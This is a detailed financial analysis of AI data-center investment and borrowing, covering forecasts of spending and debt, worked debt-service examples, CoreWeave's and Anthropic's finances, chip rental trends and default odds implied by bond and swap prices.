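Forecasters have mostly raised their estimates. In January 2026, Moody's expected at least $3 trillion of data center investment worldwide over five years, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Earlier in the year, S&P expected the five cloud companies to spend $750 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year by 2029, according to FI Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. By August, it expected six companies to spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2027, and adding SpaceX probably explains only a small part of the change. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 50% to 60%. Given these revisions,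 the middle case seems more likely to be too low than too high, at least while investors are willing to fund the plans.

### Investment, financing and debt

Several longer forecasts come to $7 trillion or $10 trillion but measure different things, so they are easy to mix up. Investment is everything spent on chips, buildings and power. Financing is the money raised to pay for it, including money from shareholders. Debt is the part of financing that borrowers have to repay.

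Van Nieuwerburgh estimates investment by counting capacity. A gigawatt of AI data center costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for the building and its power supply. He expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. At $41 billion each, the 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion, but his total for 2025 to 2032 is $10.3 trillion. The difference presumably covers rising costs and early spending on the later sites. The $10.3 trillion averages 3.63% of US economic output a year. He estimates that railroad investment averaged about 2.2% a year between 1870 and 1890, as 许 reports in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

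Anyone can change the inputs to this method, but the result depends heavily on how many gigawatts get built. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Concrete, Silicon, & Leverage*, projects that US capacity will grow from 25 to only 70 gigawatts over five years. At $41 billion each, the additional 45 gigawatts would cost about $1.8 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh lowered his total to nearly $9 trillion in a later version of the paper, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion*. The economy's growth rate matters much less. He told a Brookings podcast that even if US output grew by 4% a year after inflation, the investment would still average about 3% of output.

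In *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*, Jones (2026) reports that S&P expects its six companies to spend more than $7 trillion on AI between 2025 and 2030. Subtracting about $400 billion for 2025 and the figures for 2026 and 2027 leaves about $4.4 trillion for 2028 through 2030, or just under $1.5 trillion a year. S&P therefore seems to expect spending to level off after 2027 without falling. It doesn't expect the six companies' free cash flow to recover until 2029, so borrowing would probably continue well past the end of Palihapitiya's forecast. Stock analysts are more cautious. Their average forecasts total $5.3 trillion by 2030 for the five companies without SpaceX, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026).

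Emmanuel Roman, Pimco's chief executive, expects AI companies to need about $2 trillion a year to pay for capital expenditure, or $10 trillion over five years. 钛媒体 calls this financing, but 新浪财经 (2026) calls it debt. The first description is more plausible because, at S&P's spending rate, $2 trillion a year of debt would exceed everything the six companies spend on AI, including what they pay for from their own cash. Roman made the estimate at a conference, and its method is unclear.

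Tunguz forecasts debt directly, expecting data center operators and hyperscalers to issue $4 trillion of it over five years to fund 80% of a global buildout costing about $5 trillion. That share is probably too high, because borrowing typically covers 65% to 75% of a single data center's cost, according to his own notes, and hyperscalers pay for many sites largely from operating cash flow. If debt covered 32% of the cost, as in FactSet's figure, a $5 trillion buildout would add only $1.6 trillion of debt.

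A forecast of $7 trillion in AI debt by 2029, attributed to the research firm SemiAnalysis, is unconfirmed, and its scope and method are unclear. It is easy to confuse with S&P's $7 trillion figure, which is for capital expenditure. To reach $7 trillion from the Federal Reserve's count of $1.1 trillion, borrowers would have to add almost $6 trillion in a little over three years. That is nearly $1.9 trillion a year, about twice what the middle case implies for 2027. The forecast is more plausible if it includes leases or private loans that the Federal Reserve's count leaves out.

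| Forecaster | Total | Average per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P, in Jones | More than $7 trillion, 2025–2030 | $1.2 trillion | Investment by six US companies |
| Stock analysts, in S&P Global | $5.3 trillion by 2030 | $1.1 trillion | Investment by five US companies |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September draft | $10.3 trillion, 2025–2032 | $1.3 trillion | Investment in the United States |
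| Roman, in 钛媒体 | $10 trillion over five years | $2 trillion | Financing |
| Tunguz | $4 trillion over five years | $0.8 trillion | Debt issued |
| SemiAnalysis, unconfirmed | $7 trillion by 2029 | Unclear | Debt, probably outstanding |

The amount of debt that a given investment creates depends mainly on who owns the data centers. The big cloud companies have recently borrowed 32% of what they invest. At that rate, Van Nieuwerburgh's investment figure of $10.3 trillion would mean about $3.3 trillion of debt. If developers and special-purpose vehicles owned all the data centers and borrowed 70% of the cost, the debt would be about $7.2 trillion. Ownership is shifting toward developers and these vehicles, so debt could grow faster than investment.

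### Whether investors can absorb it

Roman doubts that they can do so indefinitely. He compared his $2 trillion a year with a US bond market of about $12 trillion and said the amount would eventually become too big. He must have meant corporate bonds, since the Treasury market is far larger. If companies raised all $2 trillion by selling corporate bonds, that market would have to grow by about 17% in the first year. The middle case of $810 billion to $1.05 trillion for all AI borrowers equals 7% to 9% of the market, and some of that money would come from banks and private lenders.

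But at the same event, Roman called AI financing deals attractive and said that Pimco had more coming, according to AsiaOne. A lender can reasonably like the deals available now and still think total borrowing will end up too large. Pimco also benefits when borrowers believe money is scarce, because they will accept higher interest rates.

Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, shared the stage with Roman and was more confident. Gray thought demand for computing power was running well ahead of supply. He pointed out that Meta, Google and Oracle were raising money from shareholders and that SpaceX and Anthropic were going public, and he expected the industry to need "multiple forms of capital". He was in effect telling Roman that the bond market won't have to supply all the money.

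The five cloud companies issued roughly $260 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, the middle of the published range. In the middle case for 2027, the funding equations imply that share sales would have to rise from $100 billion to $240 billion to keep the six companies' new debt at that level. That is possible if investors stay enthusiastic. But if they began to doubt AI, share prices would probably fall and shares would be harder to sell, so shareholders might provide less money when the companies needed it most.

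In the CNBC interview *Jon Gray on Investing in the AI Buildout*, Blackstone's Gray argues that debt markets are large enough for AI because Americans finance about $700 billion of cars and a couple of trillion dollars of housing every year. The amounts are comparable to AI borrowing, but much of the car and housing lending replaces loans that people are paying off, and it is spread over millions of borrowers. An investor who buys AI bonds soon holds a lot of debt from Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and many funds limit how much they can lend to any one company. These limits may restrict AI borrowing long before the market as a whole runs out of money.

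Gray also has an interest in the answer, since Blackstone earns money from arranging these deals. But one of the deals is good evidence for his view. In late October Blackstone agreed with Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley to provide $63 billion for Broadcom chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will use, almost twice the size of Anthropic's $35 billion chip deal from June.

Even if investors absorb the debt, borrowing may become more expensive for everyone else. In its introduction to an August discussion with Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, the Council on Foreign Relations linked AI financing to Treasury yields, which were near their highest since before the 2008 financial crisis. Government borrowing and inflation also affect those yields, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from AI.

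### What would slow the borrowing

Delays in connecting data centers to the grid are the most likely thing to slow borrowing in the short term. Van Nieuwerburgh considers power, transmission capacity and suitable sites as important to the expansion as better chips and models. If a connection is late, a company can postpone about $27 billion of the $41 billion cost of each gigawatt by ordering equipment later. If 5 gigawatts were delayed from 2027 to 2028 before anyone had bought the equipment, spending in 2027 would fall by about $137 billion. In the middle case, new debt would fall from $400 billion to about $263 billion.

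Most of that borrowing would only move into 2028, and the amount might grow, since Van Nieuwerburgh puts the rise in construction costs at about 4% a year. A delay also reduces borrowing through 2027 only if it comes before the company borrows for the building or the chips. After that, the company may have to borrow more to pay the interest while the site waits for power.

Spending cuts would reduce borrowing more permanently, and credit ratings could force some companies to consider them. According to 鲍, S&P may lower a company's rating if its debt, leases and similar obligations exceed a certain multiple of EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. The limit is about 1 times EBITDA for Microsoft, which has a very high rating to protect, and 4.5 times for Oracle. Amazon could come under pressure around 2027 unless its profits grow or its spending slows.

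A lower credit rating would inconvenience Amazon, but it would be much more serious for Oracle. S&P cut Oracle's rating in July to the lowest investment grade, so another downgrade would turn about $117 billion of its bonds into high-yield debt, which many funds aren't allowed to buy. Oracle therefore has the strongest reason to sell shares or build more slowly, but it has signed contracts that require it to keep building.

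S&P Global recommends watching for early signs of a slowdown, including changes in business customers' use of AI, supply and demand for chips, and the hyperscalers' spending plans. Customers' use of AI would probably change first, because companies usually commit to their spending plans many months ahead.

Lenders could also refuse to lend. By mid-October, bonds from CoreWeave and similar borrowers had fallen to what Jones calls increasingly stressed levels, although S&P saw no need to change its ratings. EconoTimes' *Blackstone COO Says CoreWeave's Fundamentals Remain Strong Amid Funding Strain* reports that Gray thought CoreWeave's business was sound but said neoclouds would find it hard to finance the capacity they had promised. If lenders refused only the neoclouds, total borrowing might not fall much, because the neoclouds' customers would still want the computing power and a hyperscaler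 with better credit could borrow to build it.

Much more borrowing would stop if lenders also refused the hyperscalers, and that refusal could begin outside the AI industry. 金融界 reports that Roman named higher US interest rates, a wider war in the Middle East and a financial crisis in the euro area as possible triggers for a downturn in which some AI financing would no longer be sustainable. Alphabet and Microsoft could respond by cutting their spending plans to what they can fund from their operations. A developer with a half-built data center could not do the same, because the building earns no rent until it is finished.

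## Testing whether the borrowers can repay

A neocloud has to repay its lenders from the rent it charges for its chips. The usual check on whether that rent is enough is debt service cover, the cash available for debt payments divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. At 1.0, the borrower has just enough to pay, and below that it has to use savings, raise new money or miss a payment.

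### A loan for $1 billion of chips

Take a neocloud that buys $1 billion of chips with $800 million of borrowed money and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over five years. If r is the interest rate:

yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−5)

The payment is about $206 million at 9% and $239 million at 15%. The chips bring in $280 million a year after the neocloud has paid for power, staff and the building.

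| Cash available | Cover at 9% | Cover at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| $280 million | 1.36 | 1.17 |
| $210 million, after a fall in rents | 1.02 | 0.88 |

If customers pay $380 million in rent and the running costs are $100 million, an 18% fall in rents cuts the remaining cash by about a quarter, because the running costs stay the same.

A rate of 15% is high but plausible. In *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found interest rates between 2.25 and 13 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US rate. Two of the older loans set repayments partly so that projected cash from customer contracts stays at 1.40 times the remaining debt payments. Even a ratio of 1.36 is slightly too low by that standard. A lender who wanted a ratio of 1.40 would lend the invented neocloud $778 million at 9%, or $670 million at 15%.

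The date when the principal falls due can matter as much as the interest rate. Suppose the neocloud pays only interest for five years and repays the whole $800 million at the end. At 9%, its cover is 3.9 for four years and then 0.3 in the fifth. If it has saved the surplus from the first four years, it will have $832 million and can pay easily. A fast-growing neocloud has probably spent the surplus on more chips, so it needs a new loan to repay the old one.

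### CoreWeave's latest accounts

CoreWeave's debt rose by about $11 billion in three months, to $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that revenue for the quarter rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, while the net loss grew from $110 million to $709 million. Interest was $846 million, four times the company's operating income. LongYield described the previous quarter's loss of $626 million as essentially what CoreWeave paid its lenders.

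Operating income understates the cash available because it deducts depreciation, which uses no cash. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives most of the figures for a better test.

| July to September 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 1,975 |
| Interest, added back | 846 |
| Cash before debt payments | 2,821 |
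| Interest plus principal repaid on the three oldest chip loans | 1,907 |
| Debt service cover | 1.48 |

The result is approximate because the interest a company records in its accounts differs slightly from what it pays in the period, and because the table leaves out monthly repayments on a newer loan.

A bigger problem is that $2,127 million of the cash came from customers paying for services CoreWeave hadn't yet delivered. Without those advances, cover drops to 0.36. That figure is too harsh, because unpaid customer bills also grew by $1,741 million during the quarter, and CoreWeave should collect most of that money. Leaving out both items gives cover of 1.28. So CoreWeave could pay its lenders from its operations over the summer, with a modest margin. But it had very little left for new equipment, and its free cash flow was minus $7.5 billion.

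The payments due in 2027 look harder to meet. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the principal due that year rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion in a single quarter. CoreWeave expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the last quarter of 2026, or at least $4.2 billion a year if its debt stops growing. Together, principal and interest would exceed $15 billion. At the third quarter's pace, CoreWeave would have $9.7 billion to $11.3 billion to pay them, which gives cover of 0.6 to 0.7. To reach 1.0 without new loans, it would have to increase its cash by between a third and 60%. That is possible, since revenue grew 42% in the third quarter alone, but it leaves little room for delays.

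The cash also has to reach the company that owes the debt. CoreWeave puts each large deal in a subsidiary with its own loan, and the customer's payments repay that loan before any money reaches the parent company. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* reports the finance chief's account that each deployment pays down its debt first and then generates cash. This is good for the subsidiary's lenders, but Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the 2027 principal, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, lies outside these loans. The parent must repay that amount from cash left over in the subsidiaries or from new funding.

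The parent also guarantees most of the subsidiaries' loans, and lenders can pursue it for $41.6 billion of the total debt. Under one of the older loans, if a customer negotiates a lower price, the repayments don't fall unless the lenders agree, so CoreWeave has to make up the difference from elsewhere.

In November CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company didn't intend to sell more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. Such debt accounted for $14.5 billion of the $25.9 billion increase in CoreWeave's debt in the first nine months of 2026. The company now expects to rely mainly on loans tied to contracts, credit from suppliers, its own cash flow and customers' advance payments. It says the contract loans can pay for 70% to 100% of the equipment. If they covered 70% and capital expenditure stayed at its 2026 level of at least $37 billion, the parent would have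 to find about $11 billion a year for the rest.

Advance payments should help a lot at first. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion of them within three months, including more than $3 billion for equipment that is already running. They carry no interest, and customers who pay early must badly want the capacity. But each payment is money CoreWeave would otherwise have collected later, so cover improves when it arrives and worsens in the period when CoreWeave provides the service.

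### What the contracts are worth to lenders

CoreWeave's customers had signed contracts worth $132.5 billion by the end of September, 2.8 times the company's debt. CoreWeave calls this its revenue backlog, and the total includes some amounts that it only estimates it will earn. It must deliver the service to earn any of the money.

Much of the revenue from the backlog will go on power, staff and rent. In the third quarter, CoreWeave turned about two-thirds of its revenue into cash before interest, excluding the advances and the unpaid bills. At that rate, the backlog would yield $88 billion, almost twice the debt. However, the company has yet to buy many of the chips it needs to serve these contracts, so its debt will grow before most of the money arrives.

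Data center rent is an operating cost, so each lease that begins as a new site opens further reduces the cash available to repay lenders. CoreWeave's future lease agreements totaled $39.1 billion in the autumn of 2025, and the current total is unconfirmed.

CoreWeave depends less on any single customer than it did in 2024. Sean (2026) reports in *Customer Concentration, Explained* that CoreWeave's largest customer supplied 30% of its revenue in the September quarter, compared with 33% at Nebius, another large neocloud. In 2024, two customers supplied about 77% of CoreWeave's revenue, according to the annual report text reproduced in *Wiki/Primary documents*. Both neoclouds identify their big customers only by letter.

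Losing the 30% customer would still be very serious. If CoreWeave's costs stayed the same, it would lose $1.1 billion of cash a quarter, and its cover would fall from 1.28 to 0.70. The contracts make a sudden departure unlikely. In 2025, OpenAI committed up to $6.5 billion through May 2031, and Meta up to $14.2 billion through December 2031. Meta can pay from advertising revenue, so its commitment is worth more to a lender than a similar one from an AI lab.

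### Musk's warning and the neoclouds since

In his reply to Palihapitiya on October 25, Musk wrote that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death and consolidation". He argued that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that get nearly all their revenue from AI data centers. He made an exception for his own company, SpaceX, which had raised $40 billion in debt and also earns money from its Starlink satellite internet service.

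SpaceX competes with the neoclouds, so Musk isn't a neutral observer. InterCapital reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029. If lenders stopped funding the neoclouds, SpaceX would have fewer rivals for contracts like this one.

Musk also overstated how far lenders had retreated. That same month, Blackstone and three banks agreed on a $63 billion deal for chips for Anthropic, which has no business outside AI. A CoreWeave spokesperson told Osmonbekov that lenders distinguish between speculative capacity and companies with contracts, creditworthy customers and a record of delivery. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, but the $2.6 billion loan it closed in the third quarter supports the claim.

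For other neoclouds the warning was closer to the truth. Nebius borrowed from Citi for 364 days while participants in the high-yield bond market waited for the US midterm elections to pass, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). This is a bridge loan, which a borrower takes out assuming it can soon replace it with longer-term debt. Nebius will need a willing lender when the loan comes due.

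Shareholders were as nervous as lenders. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in October, then rose more than 7% in after-hours trading after it published its results, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). The Japanese site クラウド Watch said investors were selling neoclouds even though demand for AI chips was strong. The fall also means CoreWeave will raise less from each of the up to 35 million new shares it plans to sell.

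Microsoft pulled out of a British data center project with the neocloud Nscale in October. Wheatley (2026) suggests in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that the decision could upset Nscale's plan to sell shares to the public. A neocloud can therefore lose investors as well as rent when a project is canceled.

No large neocloud is confirmed to have defaulted since Musk's warning. Kulp (2026) still treated a failure as hypothetical on November 23 in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*. One of the experts interviewed there expected a failed neocloud's equipment to stay in use under a new owner, probably at a lower price. That would reassure customers, but the lower price would mean a loss for lenders.

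The research firm Gartner predicted in October that 80% of neoclouds would stop operating by 2030, Osmonbekov reports. According to a milder headline in クラウド Watch, more than 80% will struggle to stay independent. If both describe the same forecast, the wording matters a lot to lenders, because a buyer with good credit may take over a neocloud's loans and repay them in full.

### The AI labs that pay the rent

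The value of a neocloud's contract depends on the customer's ability to pay, and many of the largest customers are AI labs. Anthropic's accounts are the easiest to check because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before its planned share sale.

Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Of that, $34 billion was an accounting charge that presumably used no cash, which leaves about $8 billion. Revenue grew 12-fold that year and kept growing in 2026, with $16.8 billion in the third quarter and positive free cash flow. Parekh (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* that revenue had overtaken the cost of computing power.

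Anthropic's future payments are much larger than its present income, but published totals differ:

| Source | Anthropic's commitments | Years of revenue at the third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|
| Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* | $441 billion | 6.6 |
| Dina | $518 billion, computing power it mostly can't cancel | 7.7 |
| Parekh | About $800 billion | 11.9 |

The totals probably differ because they cover different obligations. If Anthropic pays $518 billion evenly over ten years, it will pay $52 billion a year, or 77% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. If revenue doubles, the share falls to 39%, which looks affordable. If revenue stops growing, Anthropic will have less than a quarter of it left for staff, taxes and everything else. Anthropic has committed to paying, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*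 that its customers can leave at any time.

Some of these promises are weaker than they look. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth up to $45 billion over its full term, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is firm at any moment. The easy exit helps Anthropic stay solvent, but it makes repayment less certain for a lender who was counting on the contract to cover a loan for chips. SpaceX does at least have revenue from Starlink to fall back on.

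A lender who depends on rent from OpenAI has much less information to judge it by than one who depends on rent from Anthropic. OpenAI has filed for a stock-market listing only confidentially, and Parekh expects it to go public in 2027. Its current losses are unconfirmed. In late 2025 its promised spending was about 70 times its yearly revenue, but revenue has presumably grown a lot since then, so the ratio is out of date.

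One lab's disappointing year can hurt several borrowers at once. In a hypothetical case, three neoclouds each have the $800 million loan at 9% and the $280 million of yearly cash from the example above, and each gets $150 million of its rent from the same lab. The lab's sales fall short, and it persuades all three to accept half that rent. Each neocloud loses $75 million and its cover drops from 1.36 to just under 1.0, so a total rent cut of $225 million puts $2.4 billion of loans at risk.

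A lab would probably try to cut its most flexible contracts first and keep paying for capacity it can't easily replace. So the damage would be uneven and depend on exit clauses that outsiders mostly can't read.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic and owns part of the company. In April 2026 it committed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, having already invested $8 billion, according to InterCapital. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon's total investment could therefore equal up to a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend.

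Nvidia has a similar relationship with CoreWeave. It bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in 2026, and CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips. CoreWeave's credit from suppliers rose from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion in the third quarter. This credit lets CoreWeave pay for equipment later, but it is ordinary debt that the parent company has to repay.

Critics call these deals circular because money can return to the company that supplied it. If a chip maker invests $10 million in a neocloud and the neocloud spends it on the chip maker's chips, the chip maker reports $10 million of sales even though no outside customer has paid for AI. A lender who takes those sales as evidence of demand will be too optimistic.

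The investments also expose a supplier to several losses at once. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon could lose some cloud revenue and some of the value of its Anthropic shares, while still owing money on the data centers it had built for Anthropic. Nvidia would face the same problem if CoreWeave failed. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* raises the question of how many young cloud companies Nvidia can support. A supplier is most likely to withdraw its support when many customers need it, because its own sales will be falling too.

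This criticism is strongest when the supplier's money pays for most of the purchase. It is weaker for Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion from customers in one quarter and has to fund at least two-thirds of its payments to Amazon with money from sources other than Amazon. Money raised by selling shares also protects lenders, since Anthropic doesn't have to repay it. And a supplier with money at stake has a reason to rescue a customer that a bank would abandon.

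Amazon's support for Anthropic includes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The facility, recorded in Amazon's accounts, expires 30 months after Anthropic goes public, so Anthropic couldn't count on it in a crisis several years from now.

### How long chips keep earning

A five-year loan is safe only if the chips earn enough for five years or a customer has promised to pay for that long. The evidence on chip earnings changed direction in 2026.

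Rents fell steeply before then. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) reports a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the short-term rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, or roughly a third a year. If the invented neocloud's $380 million of rent fell by a third after the first year, its cover at 9% would drop to about 0.7 in the second year.

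Feeley also argues that chips lose value faster than borrowers repay the loans against them. After two years the invented neocloud still owes $521 million at 9%. If the resale value of its chips had fallen by 57%, as the rents did, they would be worth $430 million. A lender who seized and sold them would be short by $91 million, before any costs.

Then rents rose, and in August 2026 CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) described the rent for older chips as "at or above where it was years ago". In November the company's managers said chips from Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper generations, which date from 2020 and 2022, cost 30% to 50% more to rent than in the second quarter. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so this is direct evidence against the idea that an AI chip is worthless after three years.

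The two accounts can both be true if short-term rents recovered strongly in 2026, or if CoreWeave's prices had never fallen as far as the short-term market. CoreWeave gave only general ranges, and it benefits if lenders believe old chips hold their value. Still, its revenue beat its own forecast without a matching rise in working capacity, which suggests the price increases were real. Global Data Center Hub attributes part of the strong quarter to scarcity and expects that part to end when supply catches up.

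The period over which owners depreciate their chips is poor evidence of whether they can repay their debts. Feeley notes that owners lengthened this period while rents were falling. A longer period raises reported profit but brings in no cash, so it doesn't change debt service cover.

### Chips that are waiting for power

The idle chips that Palihapitiya forecast for 2027 would reduce cover sharply. If the invented neocloud's chips have no power for their first six months, they bring in $140 million that year instead of $280 million, and cover at 9% falls to 0.68.

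CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power at the end of September but was using only about 1.7. The other 2.9 gigawatts was mostly under development rather than idle. The gap grew in the third quarter, when CoreWeave signed contracts for more than 900 megawatts and switched on about 200.

CoreWeave's equipment spending is a more worrying sign. The company brought deliveries forward, which pushed capital expenditure to $14.5 billion in the quarter, at least $1 billion above its forecast, but it didn't raise its forecast for the power it would be using by year-end. Some of the new equipment may still be being installed. But if the power is late, CoreWeave will be paying interest on chips that bring in no revenue.

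In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its capital expenditure forecast for the year from at least $20 billion to at most $14 billion and lowered its revenue forecast, partly because another company was late delivering a data center. Fortune (2025) reported that the affected customer accepted a later start and kept the full value of the contract. That was good for CoreWeave's lenders, but a customer with several suppliers might be less willing to wait.

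### Growth against cheaper computing

The case for repayment is that demand has grown faster than supply, so customers are paying more. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, for a total of about 37.5%. Customers have paid in advance on 70% of its deals this year, and Amazon's chief executive expects the shortage to last beyond 2028. Anthropic's growth shows that at least one of the labs paying these prices has real customers of its own. If the invented neocloud could raise its rents by 25%, its cover at 9% would rise from 1.36 to 1.8.

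Long contracts limit that gain, because a neocloud with prices fixed for five years can't charge more halfway through. Palihapitiya was right that fixed prices leave CoreWeave exposed to rising interest rates, but they also protect it from the 57% fall in rents that hurt owners who rented out their chips for short periods.

The most important argument for doubting that the borrowers can repay is that AI may become too cheap to support the debt. If customers switch to a model that costs a fifth as much, a lab needs five times the usage to earn the same revenue. Anthropic's revenue has kept growing so far, even though most of it comes from cheaper models. But what customers like Palihapitiya's company 8090 earn from AI is much harder to measure than what they pay for it.

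Gartner calculates that data center owners across the industry need $8.6 trillion of revenue to cover their financing costs and capital spending, but it forecasts only $3.6 trillion of related revenue from businesses and consumers, or 42% of what they need. That percentage doesn't measure debt service cover, because the $8.6 trillion includes spending funded by shareholders, who would take the first losses. Long forecasts of AI revenue have also been unreliable, but revenue could far exceed this one and still fall short.

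Rents are most likely to fall when the data centers now under construction open, which may be about when contracts at today's scarcity prices expire. A neocloud with a contract that outlasts its loan can get through this if its customer stays solvent. One that has to renew its contracts or replace a bridge loan in 2027 has much less protection, even if its cover looks comfortable now.

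## Reading the price of AI debt and who would bear the losses

Investors who bought Oracle's 2031 bonds on December 4, 2026 would earn 8.47% a year if Oracle paid them in full, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. That was slightly more than the mid-October average of 8.41% for US junk bonds, reported in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026), even though Oracle still had an investment-grade rating. Prices are a useful check on the accounts because they often reflect lenders' worries long before a borrower misses a payment, but they also move for other reasons.

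### Turning a price into the odds of default

A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at today's price and receives every payment. CoreWeave's 2032 bond pays 9.625% a year on its face value, but its yield had climbed above 16% by November 6, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). At that yield, $100 of face value costs roughly $77. CoreWeave still pays the same interest on this bond, but would have to offer about 16% to sell a similar one now.

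The spread is a bond's yield minus the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar length. A credit default swap isolates the risk of default more directly because it works like insurance. At the December 4 price of 3.85%, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs about $385,000 a year. If Oracle defaults and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller of the swap pays out $6 million.

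Two equations turn either price into rough odds of default:

yearly default risk = spread ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

five-year default risk = 1 − (1 − yearly default risk)^5

Traders usually assume that a default would cost lenders 60% of what they are owed. On that assumption, Oracle's yearly risk of default is 3.85% ÷ 0.6, or 6.4%, and its five-year risk is 28%. The table shows the same calculation for other borrowers. The SpaceX and CoreWeave prices come from *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026), and the Meta figure, a bond spread, comes from the Council on Foreign Relations discussion.

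| Borrower | Price of default risk, per year | Date | Five-year default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.41% | August | 3% |
| SpaceX | 2.96% | November 25 | 22% |
| Oracle | 3.85% | December 4 | 28% |
| CoreWeave | 13.14% | November 25 | 71% |

Duprey gives 68% for CoreWeave, so the shortcut is close enough for most purposes. But the results depend on the assumed loss. If Oracle's lenders lost 80% in a default instead of 60%, the same price would imply a 22% risk of default within five years.

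These odds are probably too high as forecasts, because lenders charge for bearing risk as well as for the losses they expect. The odds are more useful for comparing borrowers, or for comparing one borrower at different times.

### How far prices moved in a year

Insuring Oracle's debt cost 1.39% a year in December 2025, the highest price in at least five years, Cooper reported for Reuters. The price rose to about 1.77% by late April, according to Treasury & Risk (2026), and 1.98% in July. 赵 reports in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* that when S&P downgraded Oracle that month, the agency said it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would need to spend up front on AI. The price reached 2.61% in October and 3.85% on December 4, after reports that OpenAI, Oracle's most important AI customer, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. By the formula above, the five-year default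 risk rose from 11% to 28% in twelve months.

CoreWeave's fall was quicker. The yield on one of its five-year bonds rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, according to The Economist, as quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). Investors also grew more nervous about stronger companies. Nvidia's swaps implied a five-year default risk of more than 7% in October, according to 董 in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！*, although insuring CoreWeave's debt still cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's in early November.

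Prices can recover just as fast. In June the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% to pay for a data center that CoreWeave would use. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reports that the comparable rate had been 10% the previous November. Anyone who judged CoreWeave by the November rate would have had to reverse that judgment by the summer, and again by October.

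CoreWeave can also pay very different interest rates on different debts at the same time. In late November, banks were preparing a multibillion-dollar loan to it at about 7%, because a contract with Meta backed the loan (Ehsan, 2026, *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*). On $1 billion, the gap between 7% and 16% is $90 million a year. Most of that gap presumably reflects Meta's promise to pay and the banks' first claim on the payments. Holders of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds have reason to dislike such loans, because each good contract pledged to a bank leaves less for them if the company fails.

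### What else moves the prices

Treasury yields directly affect corporate yields. On October 14, high inflation figures briefly pushed the ten-year Treasury yield above 5.30%, and CoreWeave's bonds fell for a second day. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, thought interest rates might have contributed but found the immediate cause hard to identify. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of company and act irrationally. Treasury yields can explain only a small part of the five-percentage-point rise in CoreWeave's yields since July, because they would have had to start near zero to explain all of it.

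The price of a default swap can also rise because a bank has made another loan, even if nobody has learned anything bad about the borrower. Banks that had made construction loans linked to Oracle bought swaps to protect themselves, and trading reached $9.2 billion in the ten weeks to December 5, 2025, up from $410 million a year earlier, Treasury & Risk (2025) reports. Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble* (2025) suggests that some buyers wanted protection because they were preparing to lend more. Orders for Oracle's latest debt were five times the amount on offer.

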